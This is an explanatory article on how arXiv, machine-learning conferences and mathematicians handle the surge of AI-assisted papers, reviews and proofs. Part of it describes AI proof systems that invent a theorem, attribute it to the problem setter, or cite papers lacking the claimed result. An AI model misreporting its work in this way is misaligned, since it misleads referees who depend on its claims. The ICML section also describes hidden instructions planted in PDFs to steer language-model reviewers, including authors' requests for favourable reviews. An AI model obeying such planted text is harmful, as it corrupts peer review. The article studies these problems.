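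Critics doubt that arXiv can enforce the rule. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, cites a study co-authored by Ginsparg. It found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint servers in 2025, and estimates that thousands of manuscripts with such references will reach arXiv every year. If there were 5,000 and each took an hour to judge, including any appeal, one person would need nearly three years of full-time work to handle them. Richardson also sees a problem with punishing only a few offenders, because the others would have little to fear.

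Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports the ban. She thinks it will mainly affect paper mills, which sell papers to would-be authors, and that research has plenty of rules but few ways of enforcing them. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv was publicizing the penalties as a deterrent, so he does not expect to catch everyone. The penalties should deter established researchers, who would miss arXiv during a year's ban, more than somebody posting a single paper to fill out a CV.

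### A limit on submissions

arXiv's next measure did not depend on detecting anything. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced on arXiv's behalf that from 1 October each submitter could post only two new papers a month. She gave these figures for submissions:

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

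The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris explains that one person could once write only so many papers, an obvious practical limit, and moderators would restrict anyone far above it. Unusually high output was a sign that took little effort to check, but AI has made it hard to interpret. She calls arXiv's new limit a stopgap while the site improves its tools.

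The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) noticed that arXiv's submission limit counts a paper only against the person who submits it, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects to the limit in principle. Rejected papers count towards it, and she thinks arXiv has tied the pace of science to the hours its volunteers can spare.

According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received 42,000 papers in October. That was 4% more than in September, while growth over the previous two years had averaged about 3% a month. One month of data can't show what would have happened without the limit, but the limit may do little to slow submissions. Ginsparg said in 2025 that the surge came mainly from new submitters, and the limit doesn't affect a newcomer with one paper. It does give prolific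 authors a reason to choose their best two papers, and this triage requires no work from moderators.

### The magic-square paper

The reviewer who rejected Fukui's magic-square paper also relied on a quick sign, the long record of failed proofs of the same problem, before recommending Lean. In 2008, Aaronson had dismissed computer-checkable proofs as no help to someone who already had an ordinary paper in hand. By 2026, AI coding agents had made it reasonable to ask for a Lean proof even from an author who had never written Lean.

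The sixty-page paper argued by induction, which means proving the smallest cases and then showing that each further case follows from earlier ones. Fukui sorted the cases by k, the number of different primes that divide the square's entries and leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Lean accepted the proof for k up to 2, but the general step failed because it needed certain expressions never to equal a square number, and the manuscript had shown only the weaker property that they were not squares of polynomials. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, a square number.

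Lean confirmed that the theorem holds if the missing claim does, but it did not identify a faulty line. Fukui had to write the claim out as an explicit assumption to get this result, and it became obvious only then that the sixty pages contained no proof of it. Anyone who wants to repair the proof can now start from that claim.

Other journals rejected different papers by Fukui that year as hard to read, out of scope or apparently AI-written. Fukui accepts that some of these criticisms were fair, but none of them involved checking the mathematics.

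### Ramanujan and Zhang

The usual example given against judging by cheap signs is Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk in Madras without a degree who wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy in 1913. His letter contained pages of formulas, mostly without proofs and with little reference to earlier work. By the standards of Aaronson's list, Hardy should have stopped reading. But Hardy recognized some of the formulas and managed to prove others with effort, which made it easier to believe the ones that were unlike anything he had seen. Checking a sample of claims in this way is even easier today, because a computer can often compare the two sides of a formula to a hundred decimal places in a moment.

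In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl imagines receiving a letter like Ramanujan's today. She would need hours to check an ordinary proof line by line, but with a formal proof she would only have to understand the terms in the theorem. Formal proofs would help an unknown author who has a complete proof more than they would have helped Ramanujan. He sent few proofs that anyone could have formalized, so a journal that required Lean files would have rejected his work.

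In April 2013 Yitang Zhang sent the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. Nobody had proved this for any fixed number before. Zhang was in his fifties, taught at the University of New Hampshire and had published very little, which counted against him. But his paper built on well-known recent work and explained how he got past the obstacle that had stopped others. The editors sent it to experts, and the journal accepted it about five weeks later. An editor who used Aaronson's list, which ignores the author's name, would probably have kept reading too.

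Ramanujan and Zhang are famous because somebody read what they sent, so their stories don't show how often editors miss correct work when they judge by superficial signs.

### Changing the signs as AI improves

AI can make a sign out of date by changing the share of submissions that are correct or how often correct submissions show the sign. The illustrative figures below show this for Aaronson's sign that the techniques look too weak. The last column comes from the same Bayes calculation as for a screen.

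| | Base rate | Correct papers with the sign | Wrong papers with the sign | Chance that a paper with the sign is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2% | 20% | 80% | 0.5% |
| More claims are correct | 30% | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| AI also finds routes that people overlooked | 30% | 50% | 80% | 21% |

An editor who rejects every paper with the sign turns away 4 correct papers in 1,000 under the first set of figures and 150 under the last. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting a paper each count as a loss of 100 units, the gain from checking such a paper perfectly rises from 0.5 to 21 units, so rejecting these papers unchecked was right before but is now a mistake.

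No single base rate fits all AI-assisted work. The best systems now prove famous conjectures, while arXiv's rejection rate has climbed since chatbots became common. Editors therefore need to know how the authors produced a result and how they checked it, and should keep separate base rates for, say, a proof with a Lean file and a proof that the author has only read through.

The two most durable signs on Aaronson's list resemble refutations. An argument that contradicts a known theorem, or that would also prove something false, is wrong whoever or whatever wrote it. Signs of polish and effort are much less useful. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came without a paper, and Fukui notes that the mathematician who released it had not yet mastered the surrounding mathematics.

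Aaronson thought that mathematicians could learn how well their signs worked because the truth about a proof comes out sooner or later, but that happens only if somebody reads the proof. Editors could test the signs by including papers that fail one in the random checks that would guard against too much trust in well-known authors, then counting how many of those papers turn out to be correct.

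## ICLR 2026: a conference's budget of reviewer hours

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which promise several reviews of nearly every submission by a fixed date. A conference can't let papers wait as a journal can, so when submissions grow faster than the number of reviewers, each reviewer gets more papers or each paper gets less care. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) is one of the largest, and it makes its reviews public.

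### About four reviews per paper

In a retrospective on its 2026 round, ICLR (2026) counts 19,525 valid submissions, 76,139 reviews and 18,054 reviewers. That is an average of 3.9 reviews per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of submissions, and authors withdrew 5,042.

The reviews took an estimated 305,000 hours, or 169 work-years, assuming four hours per review, the middle of the two-to-six-hour range reported for disciplines other than mathematics. That is more than eight times as long as the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took. Each paper got about 16 hours, more than a mathematics paper usually gets from its single referee, but four reviewers shared those hours. If the withdrawn papers received four reviews each, reviewers spent about 80,000 hours on papers that never reached a decision.

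Submissions had risen 68% from 11,603 in 2025, while ICLR's list of reviewers had grown only 18%. In October 2026 the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) gave an unofficial figure of 60,000 submissions for ICLR 2027. He was sharing a post by Denny Zhou, who said the conference had received more papers than in all its previous years combined. The last column below shows what four reviews per submission would require from a reviewer pool the size of 2026's.

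| | ICLR 2026 | 60,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 76,139 | 240,000 |
| Hours, at four per review | 305,000 | 960,000 |
| Reviews per reviewer | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| Hours per reviewer | 17 | 53 |

### How often two committees disagree

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has twice measured how consistent its reviewing decisions are. In 2014 its chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees, which reached opposite decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23%.

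Those rates are low partly because most papers are rejected. Two committees that each accepted a random 23% of the papers would disagree on only 35% of them. In both years, NeurIPS would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had run the process again.

Suppose each committee accepts 23% of papers and the two disagree on 23% of all papers. Before anyone reads a paper, the chance that the second committee will accept it is 23%. That chance rises to 50% if the first committee accepts the paper and falls to 15% if the first committee rejects it. At ICLR's rate, getting this information takes about 16 hours of reviewing per paper.

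Two careful reviewers can disagree without either being wrong, because they also judge a paper's importance. But Cortes and Lawrence later compared the 2014 scores with citations and found that reviewing had identified weak papers better than strong ones. Higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. The analysis of the 2021 experiment suggests that conferences that respond to a surge in submissions by accepting a smaller share would make more arbitrary decisions.

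### AI-written reviews at ICLR

Reviewers probably did not spend all of the 305,000 hours. In November 2025 the detection company Pangram analysed ICLR's public reviews after a researcher offered a bounty for the analysis. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reported that AI had written 15,899 reviews in full and that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. At four hours per review, the fully AI-written reviews represent about 64,000 hours. If they were distributed at random, a paper with four reviews had a 61% chance of getting at least one fully AI-written review.

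Pangram's software sorts reviews into five classes, from fully human to fully AI-generated. As a control, Pangram ran the software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated and about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI. These are Pangram's own figures, but an independent test largely supports them for purely human text.

The harder cases are reviews that a person wrote and a language model polished, which ICLR allowed. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier and had models polish them or write new ones. Pangram's detector flagged 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews as AI-written and none of the untouched human ones, but it also flagged 3.1% of the polished ones.

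An error rate of 3.1% is too high to justify punishing individual reviewers, but polishing alone cannot explain the 21% estimate. If every ICLR reviewer had written a draft and had a model polish it, the detector would have flagged about 3% of reviews. It is less certain how many reviewers worked out the main points themselves and asked a model to write them up. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes some reviews with only partial AI involvement.

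*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) had earlier estimated that AI substantially modified or produced between 6.5% and 16.9% of review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. Because the two estimates used different methods, they are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

ICLR's organizers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs, the researchers who oversee batches of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs then decided whether those reviews were poor. This form of triage avoids punishing a reviewer whose judgement was sound. ICLR had warned that people who posted very poor reviews could have their own papers rejected. Its retrospective says only that repeat offenders will leave the reviewer pool and gives no count, so outsiders can't judge the effect.

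The area chairs had little time to spare. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers, which led to threats and attempts at collusion. ICLR restored every score to what it had been before the authors replied and assigned each paper a new area chair.

### Watermarks and penalties at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) punished AI use more directly in 2026. Reviewers could state a preference between a policy that banned language models and one that allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Every submitted PDF contained a hidden instruction for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. ICML drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance.

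*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each case, and the organizers estimated the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. ICML then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because each paper's nominated reviewer had been caught.

ICML rejected these papers regardless of their quality. If it would otherwise have accepted a quarter of them, it turned away about 124 acceptable papers to deter careless reviewing. Some already had a full set of reviews, so that work was wasted.

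The trap mainly catches reviewers who give a model the PDF and paste in its answer. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model in an anonymous survey afterwards. The 795 reviews were about 1% of all ICML reviews, so most violations probably went undetected. Reviewers can also remove the hidden text once they know about it. Authors used the same trick first. *"Give only a Positive Review". What does Peer Review still certify?* (2026) reports that journalists found at least 17 preprints in 2025 with hidden instructions asking for favourable reviews.

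ICML also assigned some reviewers to the two policies at random. Dudík found almost no difference in decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This suggests that announcing a ban without better enforcement changes little. AI may still affect reviewing, since so many people in the no-AI group used it anyway.

ICLR 2027 reviewers who use a model to write or revise any part of a review must also submit an assessment they wrote independently beforehand and a log of the whole exchange, according to 机器之心's *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first reviews. When the reviews came out in November, one author posted a review that still began with a chatbot's "Certainly!" Another said a reviewer had asked for an explanation of standard deviation. These are anecdotes from annoyed authors, and decisions are not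 due until 16 December.

### Compulsory reviewing and submission limits

Conferences have also tried to make authors supply the reviewing hours their papers take up. According to *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, ICML authors must nominate a qualified reviewer with every paper they submit, and anyone submitting four or more papers must help run the reviewing. The best quarter of reviewers get free registration. ICLR 2027 requires one qualified author of each paper to review at least three other papers, and anyone who is an author on three or more papers to review at least six.

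Compulsory reviewing increases the supply of reviews as submissions grow, but not necessarily fast enough. If a different author signed up for each of 60,000 papers and did the minimum three reviews, the conference would get 180,000 reviews, but it would need 240,000 to give each paper four. It would get fewer if some authors signed up for several papers. ICLR also exempts papers without a qualified author, which made up about 20% of its 2026 submissions. Authors who are required to review may put in less effort than volunteers, although the ICML data are not enough to tell.

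ICLR therefore limited submissions for 2027. Authors may submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review, and nobody may be an author on more than 20 papers. In 2026, papers without a qualified author that went to full review were accepted about half as often as papers with an author on the programme committee, but some were excellent. About 40% of the papers without a qualified author came from people who submitted several, so the one-paper rule would have affected about 8% of all submissions and removed only some of those. The 20-paper limit would have affected fewer than 0.2% of authors. ICLR's chairs admit that 20 is too generous and that the rules tempt newcomers to offer credit to a qualified researcher who didn't do the work.

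If the figure of 60,000 is right, submissions tripled despite these limits. The number might have been higher without them, but they were too loose to keep it near the 2026 level. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, has set tighter limits for 2027, allowing 12 papers per author, or three for someone who has never had a paper accepted at any of four leading conferences.

A submission fee would charge authors directly for reviewing. At $50 an hour, for example, ICLR's 16 hours per paper would cost $800, which many students could not pay. A much smaller fee might still discourage people from submitting papers they know are weak, but it would pay for little of the reviewing.

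Conferences can also help authors find mistakes before they submit. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, offered authors free AI feedback that reviewers would never see. When ICML tried the tool, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said it had found significant gaps that took over an hour to fix. Fixing such gaps before submission saves reviewers some work, but it also removes flaws that would have made a weak paper easy to reject.

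### Rejecting papers early

Conferences can save more reviewer time by rejecting some papers after fewer reviews. The conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reviews papers in two phases. Each paper first gets at least two human reviews, and only those that pass get more reviews and a chance for the authors to reply. If ICLR had rejected 40% of its papers after two reviews, it would have saved about 60,000 hours, a fifth of its budget. Early rejection would make sense if reviewers recognize weak papers better than strong ones, but a good paper with two unlucky reviews would be rejected without further review or a chance to reply.

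Some venues reject papers before any full review. The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, because Pangram's detector classed much of their text as AI-written. Saha and colleagues note that their 3.1% error rate applies to single passages, so a polished paper would rarely have half its passages flagged by chance. But one author's style could trigger the same error throughout a paper. The detector also doesn't assess whether an argument is sound.

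An editor at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) picked ten submissions headed for rejection and invited their authors to discuss them. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their papers. Tao's proposed rule that authors must be able to give an expert-level talk on a result would also have stopped those papers. The editor picked papers that already looked bad, so the trial does not show how often a conversation would expose a paper that looks fine.

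### AI reviews beside human ones at AAAI-26

AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). It enlarged its committee to 28,000 people and gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system finished all the reviews within a day, at less than a dollar per paper.

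A language model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The review contained no score or recommendation, and it did not replace a human review.

The organizers asked authors and committee members to rate reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses, and AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria.

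| Criterion | AI rating compared with human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points nobody had considered | 0.61 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Not overemphasizing minor issues | 0.38 worse |

People chose whether to respond, and authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. Authors may rate criticism of their own papers more harshly, which could exaggerate the AI's lead. Committee members also preferred the AI reviews overall, though less strongly. In a separate test, Biswas and colleagues inserted errors into published papers, and their system found substantially more of them than a single model they simply asked for a review.

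Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. Respondents also complained about its length. If three people each spent 15 minutes on every AI review, they spent about 17,000 hours in total.

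Newer evidence favours AI more strongly. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews by well-paid experts that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews were better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. But they also cite a study of 119 medical articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT.

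A conference still has to decide which criticisms matter. Jiaxin Pei, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin quoted by 机器之心, complains that AI reviewers confuse a paper's limitations with flaws serious enough to reject it. A model can list a hundred limitations of even the best paper. Another researcher suggested asking whether fixing a problem would change the paper's main conclusion. In July 2026, TMLR began giving every submission an AI review alongside the usual human ones, but restricted the AI review to whether the work is sound.

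## First Proof and the Erdős problems: checking AI proofs by hand

Nobody has an answer key for the papers submitted to ICLR, so it is hard to tell whether reviewers judged them correctly. First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, comes closer to having one. Mathematicians contribute problems they have solved but not yet published, so the experts who judge the AI attempts know what a correct proof looks like. A website about the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős also attracts many AI proofs, but the volunteers who assess them in public usually have no known solution to compare them with.

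### An open week in February 2026

The first round had ten problems with proofs of at most five pages. The organizers posted them in February 2026, gave AI companies and the public a week to try them, and then released the solutions. They had no funding and did no formal grading. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten, but that the organizers found some attempts nearly impossible to check.

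OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February. Six days later, its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said at least five had a high chance of being correct. The company had also expected its proof for problem 2 to be right, but changed its mind after the organizers published their commentary and outside readers analysed the proof. Several other attempts were still under review.

OpenAI's staff had sometimes told the model to retry a promising strategy or to expand a proof after an expert commented on it. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. This made it hard to tell how much the model had done alone. The organizers had not enforced any rules about human help, and they decided to run the next test themselves.

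### Thirty referees for 39 solutions

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were harnesses, programs that call a model many times to work on a problem and check the results. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. They produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because a technical fault left one system without an answer to problem 6.

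The authors of each problem suggested referees, and the organizers recruited three per problem, or 30 in all. They gave each referee "modest research funding" but did not state the amount. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They read solutions labelled with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that they would not know which system had written which. Two or three referees assessed each solution, and an editorial board then chose one of four grades:

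- *Essentially flawless*: any complaints are about style. Five solutions got this grade.
- *Minor revisions*: the errors are easy to correct. Twelve got it.
- *Major revisions*: the strategy may work, but a flaw needs significant work. Three got it.
- *Reject*: the strategy is not clearly salvageable. The board rejected 19.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. The organizers told them to call a revision minor if they would trust a specialist to repair the error without anyone reviewing the repair. This grades a proof by how much more checking it will need, which an editor with few referees wants to know. A correct and comprehensible solution had to receive minor revisions or better, even if its writing or citations were bad.

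The table counts the top two grades as passes.

| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Momus used a different base model, and technical faults corrupted part of its run, so it could probably have scored higher. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

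Abouzaid and colleagues report the computing cost to the dollar but not how many hours the referees worked. If all 30 referees worked two eight-hour days, they spent 480 hours in total, or about 12 hours per solution and four to six hours per report. Journal editors gave a higher figure of eight to ten hours for an average paper, but these solutions were at most 12 pages long, and each referee read several attempts at the same problem.

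At an assumed $50 an hour, refereeing ChatGPT's ten solutions would have cost about $6,000, about fifty times the cost of generating them. For the UCLA harness, refereeing and generation would have cost similar amounts. The referees could compare each solution with the authors' own proof, which made their job easier than an ordinary journal referee's. Even so, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Moskowitz that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

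### Where the proofs went wrong

The AI systems tended to work through routine steps in meticulous detail and hurry past the hardest one, whereas human authors usually explain the difficult steps of a proof most fully. One solution explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. Others claimed that a crucial step followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result. The weak point a referee had to find was often a single sentence or citation.

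The most blatant example came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Problem 4, by the geometer Larry Guth, concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT invented a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, attributed it to one of Guth's papers, and deduced the answer from it. A human author would be unlikely to invent a theorem and attribute it to the person who set the problem. All three referees noticed, and anyone who looked up the citation would have noticed too.

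False lemmas took more work to expose. Problem 3 involves coins that land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. It asks for which p the heads always have at least a share p of the total weight with probability at least p. Three coins of equal weight rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. At p = 0.4, for example, at least two coins must land heads, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352,

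which is less than 0.4.

The hard part is proving the inequality for smaller p. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspected that proving it up to 1/3 would be about as hard as settling a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ChatGPT and the UCLA harness both claimed to reach 1/3. Each relied on a lemma comparing unequal weights with equal ones, and cited papers that did not contain it. The referees constructed a counterexample to the UCLA version and pointed out that even a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's lemma would settle another open conjecture. A referee who knew this background would have had good reason to doubt both proofs before reading them, much as Aaronson doubts breakthroughs that use weak techniques. ProofCouncil claimed the inequality only for some particular values of p, and its proof passed.

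The task in problem 5 was to decide whether a randomly changing system can have more than one equilibrium, meaning a probability distribution that stays the same over time. ChatGPT cited a result as true for every starting point, although it holds only for almost every one. The exceptions have probability zero under the known equilibrium, but a second equilibrium could be concentrated entirely on them, so the proof did not rule one out. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble isolating this error. ProofCouncil reached the same conclusion with a correct proof, using a new approach that impressed the referees.

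ProofCouncil's attempt at problem 8 was especially awkward to judge. It presented a key claim as a known fact and cited two sources, but one covered only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true but could not find it in the literature, and they spent a long time trying to prove it. When a referee has to do new research to assess a step, there is no obvious limit to how long checking can take.

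Some errors were much quicker to find. Momus began its attempt at problem 4 with two false inequalities. Multiplying all the lengths in the problem by c multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither can hold at every scale. A referee can check this scaling in minutes and may then not need to read the rest.

Correct solutions could also be slow to read. One referee described a flawless proof for problem 6 as so "interleaved and unmotivated" that checking it line by line was difficult. Problem 2 was about how short a strip of paper can be and still form a Möbius band. Three systems adapted a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. Two even reused his labels without citing his paper. Their mathematics was acceptable, but a journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human author for plagiarism.

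### Wrong answers that score less than blanks

In October, First Proof (2026) tried a different way to save its referees' time, by letting a wrong proof score below zero. It tested five systems on ten more problems, and 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank answer or an acknowledged partial result. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the test.

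Suppose a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system estimates its chance of being correct as p. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so it should submit only if p is above one half. This gives the system a reason to discard its weakest proofs before an expert sees them, provided it can estimate p.

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports the results, counting an answer as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's harness Siege three, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, none. Siege declined to answer five problems, which saved the referees about 60 hours at the 12 hours per solution estimated for the second batch. Every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors, so it saved them no time.

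ProofCouncil cost $1,888 to run and GPT-6 Astra only $36. But if refereeing a solution costs $600, the total cost per correct proof was nearly the same, at about $880 for ProofCouncil and $860 for Astra. Spending more on computing may therefore be worthwhile if it leaves referees with fewer wrong proofs to read.

These success rates also affect which solutions to check first. Under the gain-per-hour rule with equal stakes of 100 units, checking a ProofCouncil solution with a 90% chance of being right gains 10 units. Checking an Astra solution at 70% gains 30, and checking a MerLean solution at 40% gains 40. Ten problems are too few to estimate these rates precisely, and the rates may not hold for other kinds of problem. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against pooling the second and third batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

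Citations and writing improved less than correctness did. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

### Volunteers on the Erdős problems site

Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them for his own use and put them on a website. In August 2025 he added comments so visitors could discuss each problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the community that formed there. Its busiest members include Bloom, Terence Tao, a software engineer named Nat Sothanaphan, and Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics.

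Anyone can post a claimed solution, and anyone interested can check it. In November 2025 van Doorn posted progress on Problem 1102 that he had made without AI. Tao replied later that day that he had found a flaw. They quickly exchanged comments until Tao agreed the argument was correct. With an anonymous journal referee, the same misunderstanding could have led to a rejection or taken months to resolve.

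AI has made it harder for volunteers to give every claim this kind of attention. Claims that nobody has yet vouched for go on the site's growing "pending assessment" list. Bloom says people without much mathematical training now post papers of 100 to 200 pages after asking an AI to write the proof, check it and produce the manuscript. He expects that no human will ever read them.

Some contributors find their own checkers. Liam Price, who left university before finishing his studies, asks a chatbot for a proof, has a fresh copy of the chatbot criticize it, and repeats the process until the proof looks workable. He says he cannot verify the result himself. With help from Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, he has persuaded mathematicians to read his solutions. In May 2026, Price and Barreto co-authored a paper with Tao and others that resolved Problem 1196.

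On 3 August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. Those totals are a poor measure of AI's ability. According to a separate public list of AI contributions, which Tao maintains, the problems vary enormously in difficulty, people seldom report failed attempts, and a problem marked "open" may already have a solution that nobody has found. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, and some of those solutions were years old.

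### A solution that Erdős had already published

Early on Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333, a question about sums of sets of integers that he and Price had put to AI. He believed that a language model had solved an open Erdős problem entirely on its own for the first time. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

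Checking the proof line by line would not have revealed this, because a proof can be correct even when its result is already known. Barreto said he had now made the same mistake twice and asked the site's members to search the literature more thoroughly for problems marked as open.

Existing solutions turn up often enough to affect the order of checking. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind used its Gemini model to evaluate 700 of the site's open problems, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. When choosing problems for its second batch, First Proof discarded two candidates after trial runs with AI showed that the answers followed quickly from published work.

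### Problems that did not say what Erdős meant

On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price found a solution to Problem 728 with GPT-5.2 Pro, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. An earlier wording of the problem allowed a trivial solution, so they first had to know which question to answer.

The problem concerns factorials, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. The loose version is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. Both a and b must be at least some fixed fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by more than C log n, where C is a constant. If b = n, then a + b − n = a, so both products equal a!n! and the division always works. A large enough a satisfies the other conditions. This solves the problem as worded, but we learn nothing interesting about factorials from it.

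The site's users discussed what Erdős had intended and settled on a version that also requires the excess a + b − n to be less than C′ log n, for a second constant C′ larger than C. Choosing b = n now forces a to be less than C′ log n. For large n, that is smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so the shortcut fails. Barreto used Harmonic's AI tool Aristotle to certify the proof, and Sothanaphan had ChatGPT turn the formal result into ordinary mathematical prose.

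Problem 123 has a similar loophole. It concerns three whole numbers a, b and c, each at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different products of powers of a, b and c, where no product in the sum divides another. If a, b and c all equal 1, the only product is 1, so the answer to the question as written is no.

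Colin Snyder, who built an AI system called Star Fleet, lists a Lean proof of Problem 123 among 27 proposed solutions to Erdős problems. The proof assumes that a, b and c are all greater than 1 and labels this version the "intended" statement. The assumption is sensible, but Lean cannot confirm that Erdős meant it. Checking that the formal statement matches the problem Erdős meant requires more than comparing it with the website, because the website's wording may be wrong.

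### Paid referees and volunteers compared

Volunteers are faster than referees when a claim interests them. They traced Problem 333 to its source within hours and helped change OpenAI's mind about its First Proof attempt in less than a week. But volunteers have no deadlines, so claims that interest nobody can wait indefinitely. First Proof's referees gave a verdict on every solution in the second batch, and the organizers published the results nine days after testing ended. The review took months to prepare, however. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes the hundreds of manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. At the pace of the second batch, the panel would have needed weeks to check them.

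Foundations, public funders and AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, fund First Proof's refereeing, so companies with systems in the test help pay for the grading. To limit their influence, the organizers accept only unconditional donations, take no pay from them and hide the systems' names from referees. The Erdős site doesn't pay its volunteers, even though AI companies use its problems as a benchmark and gain publicity when their models solve one.

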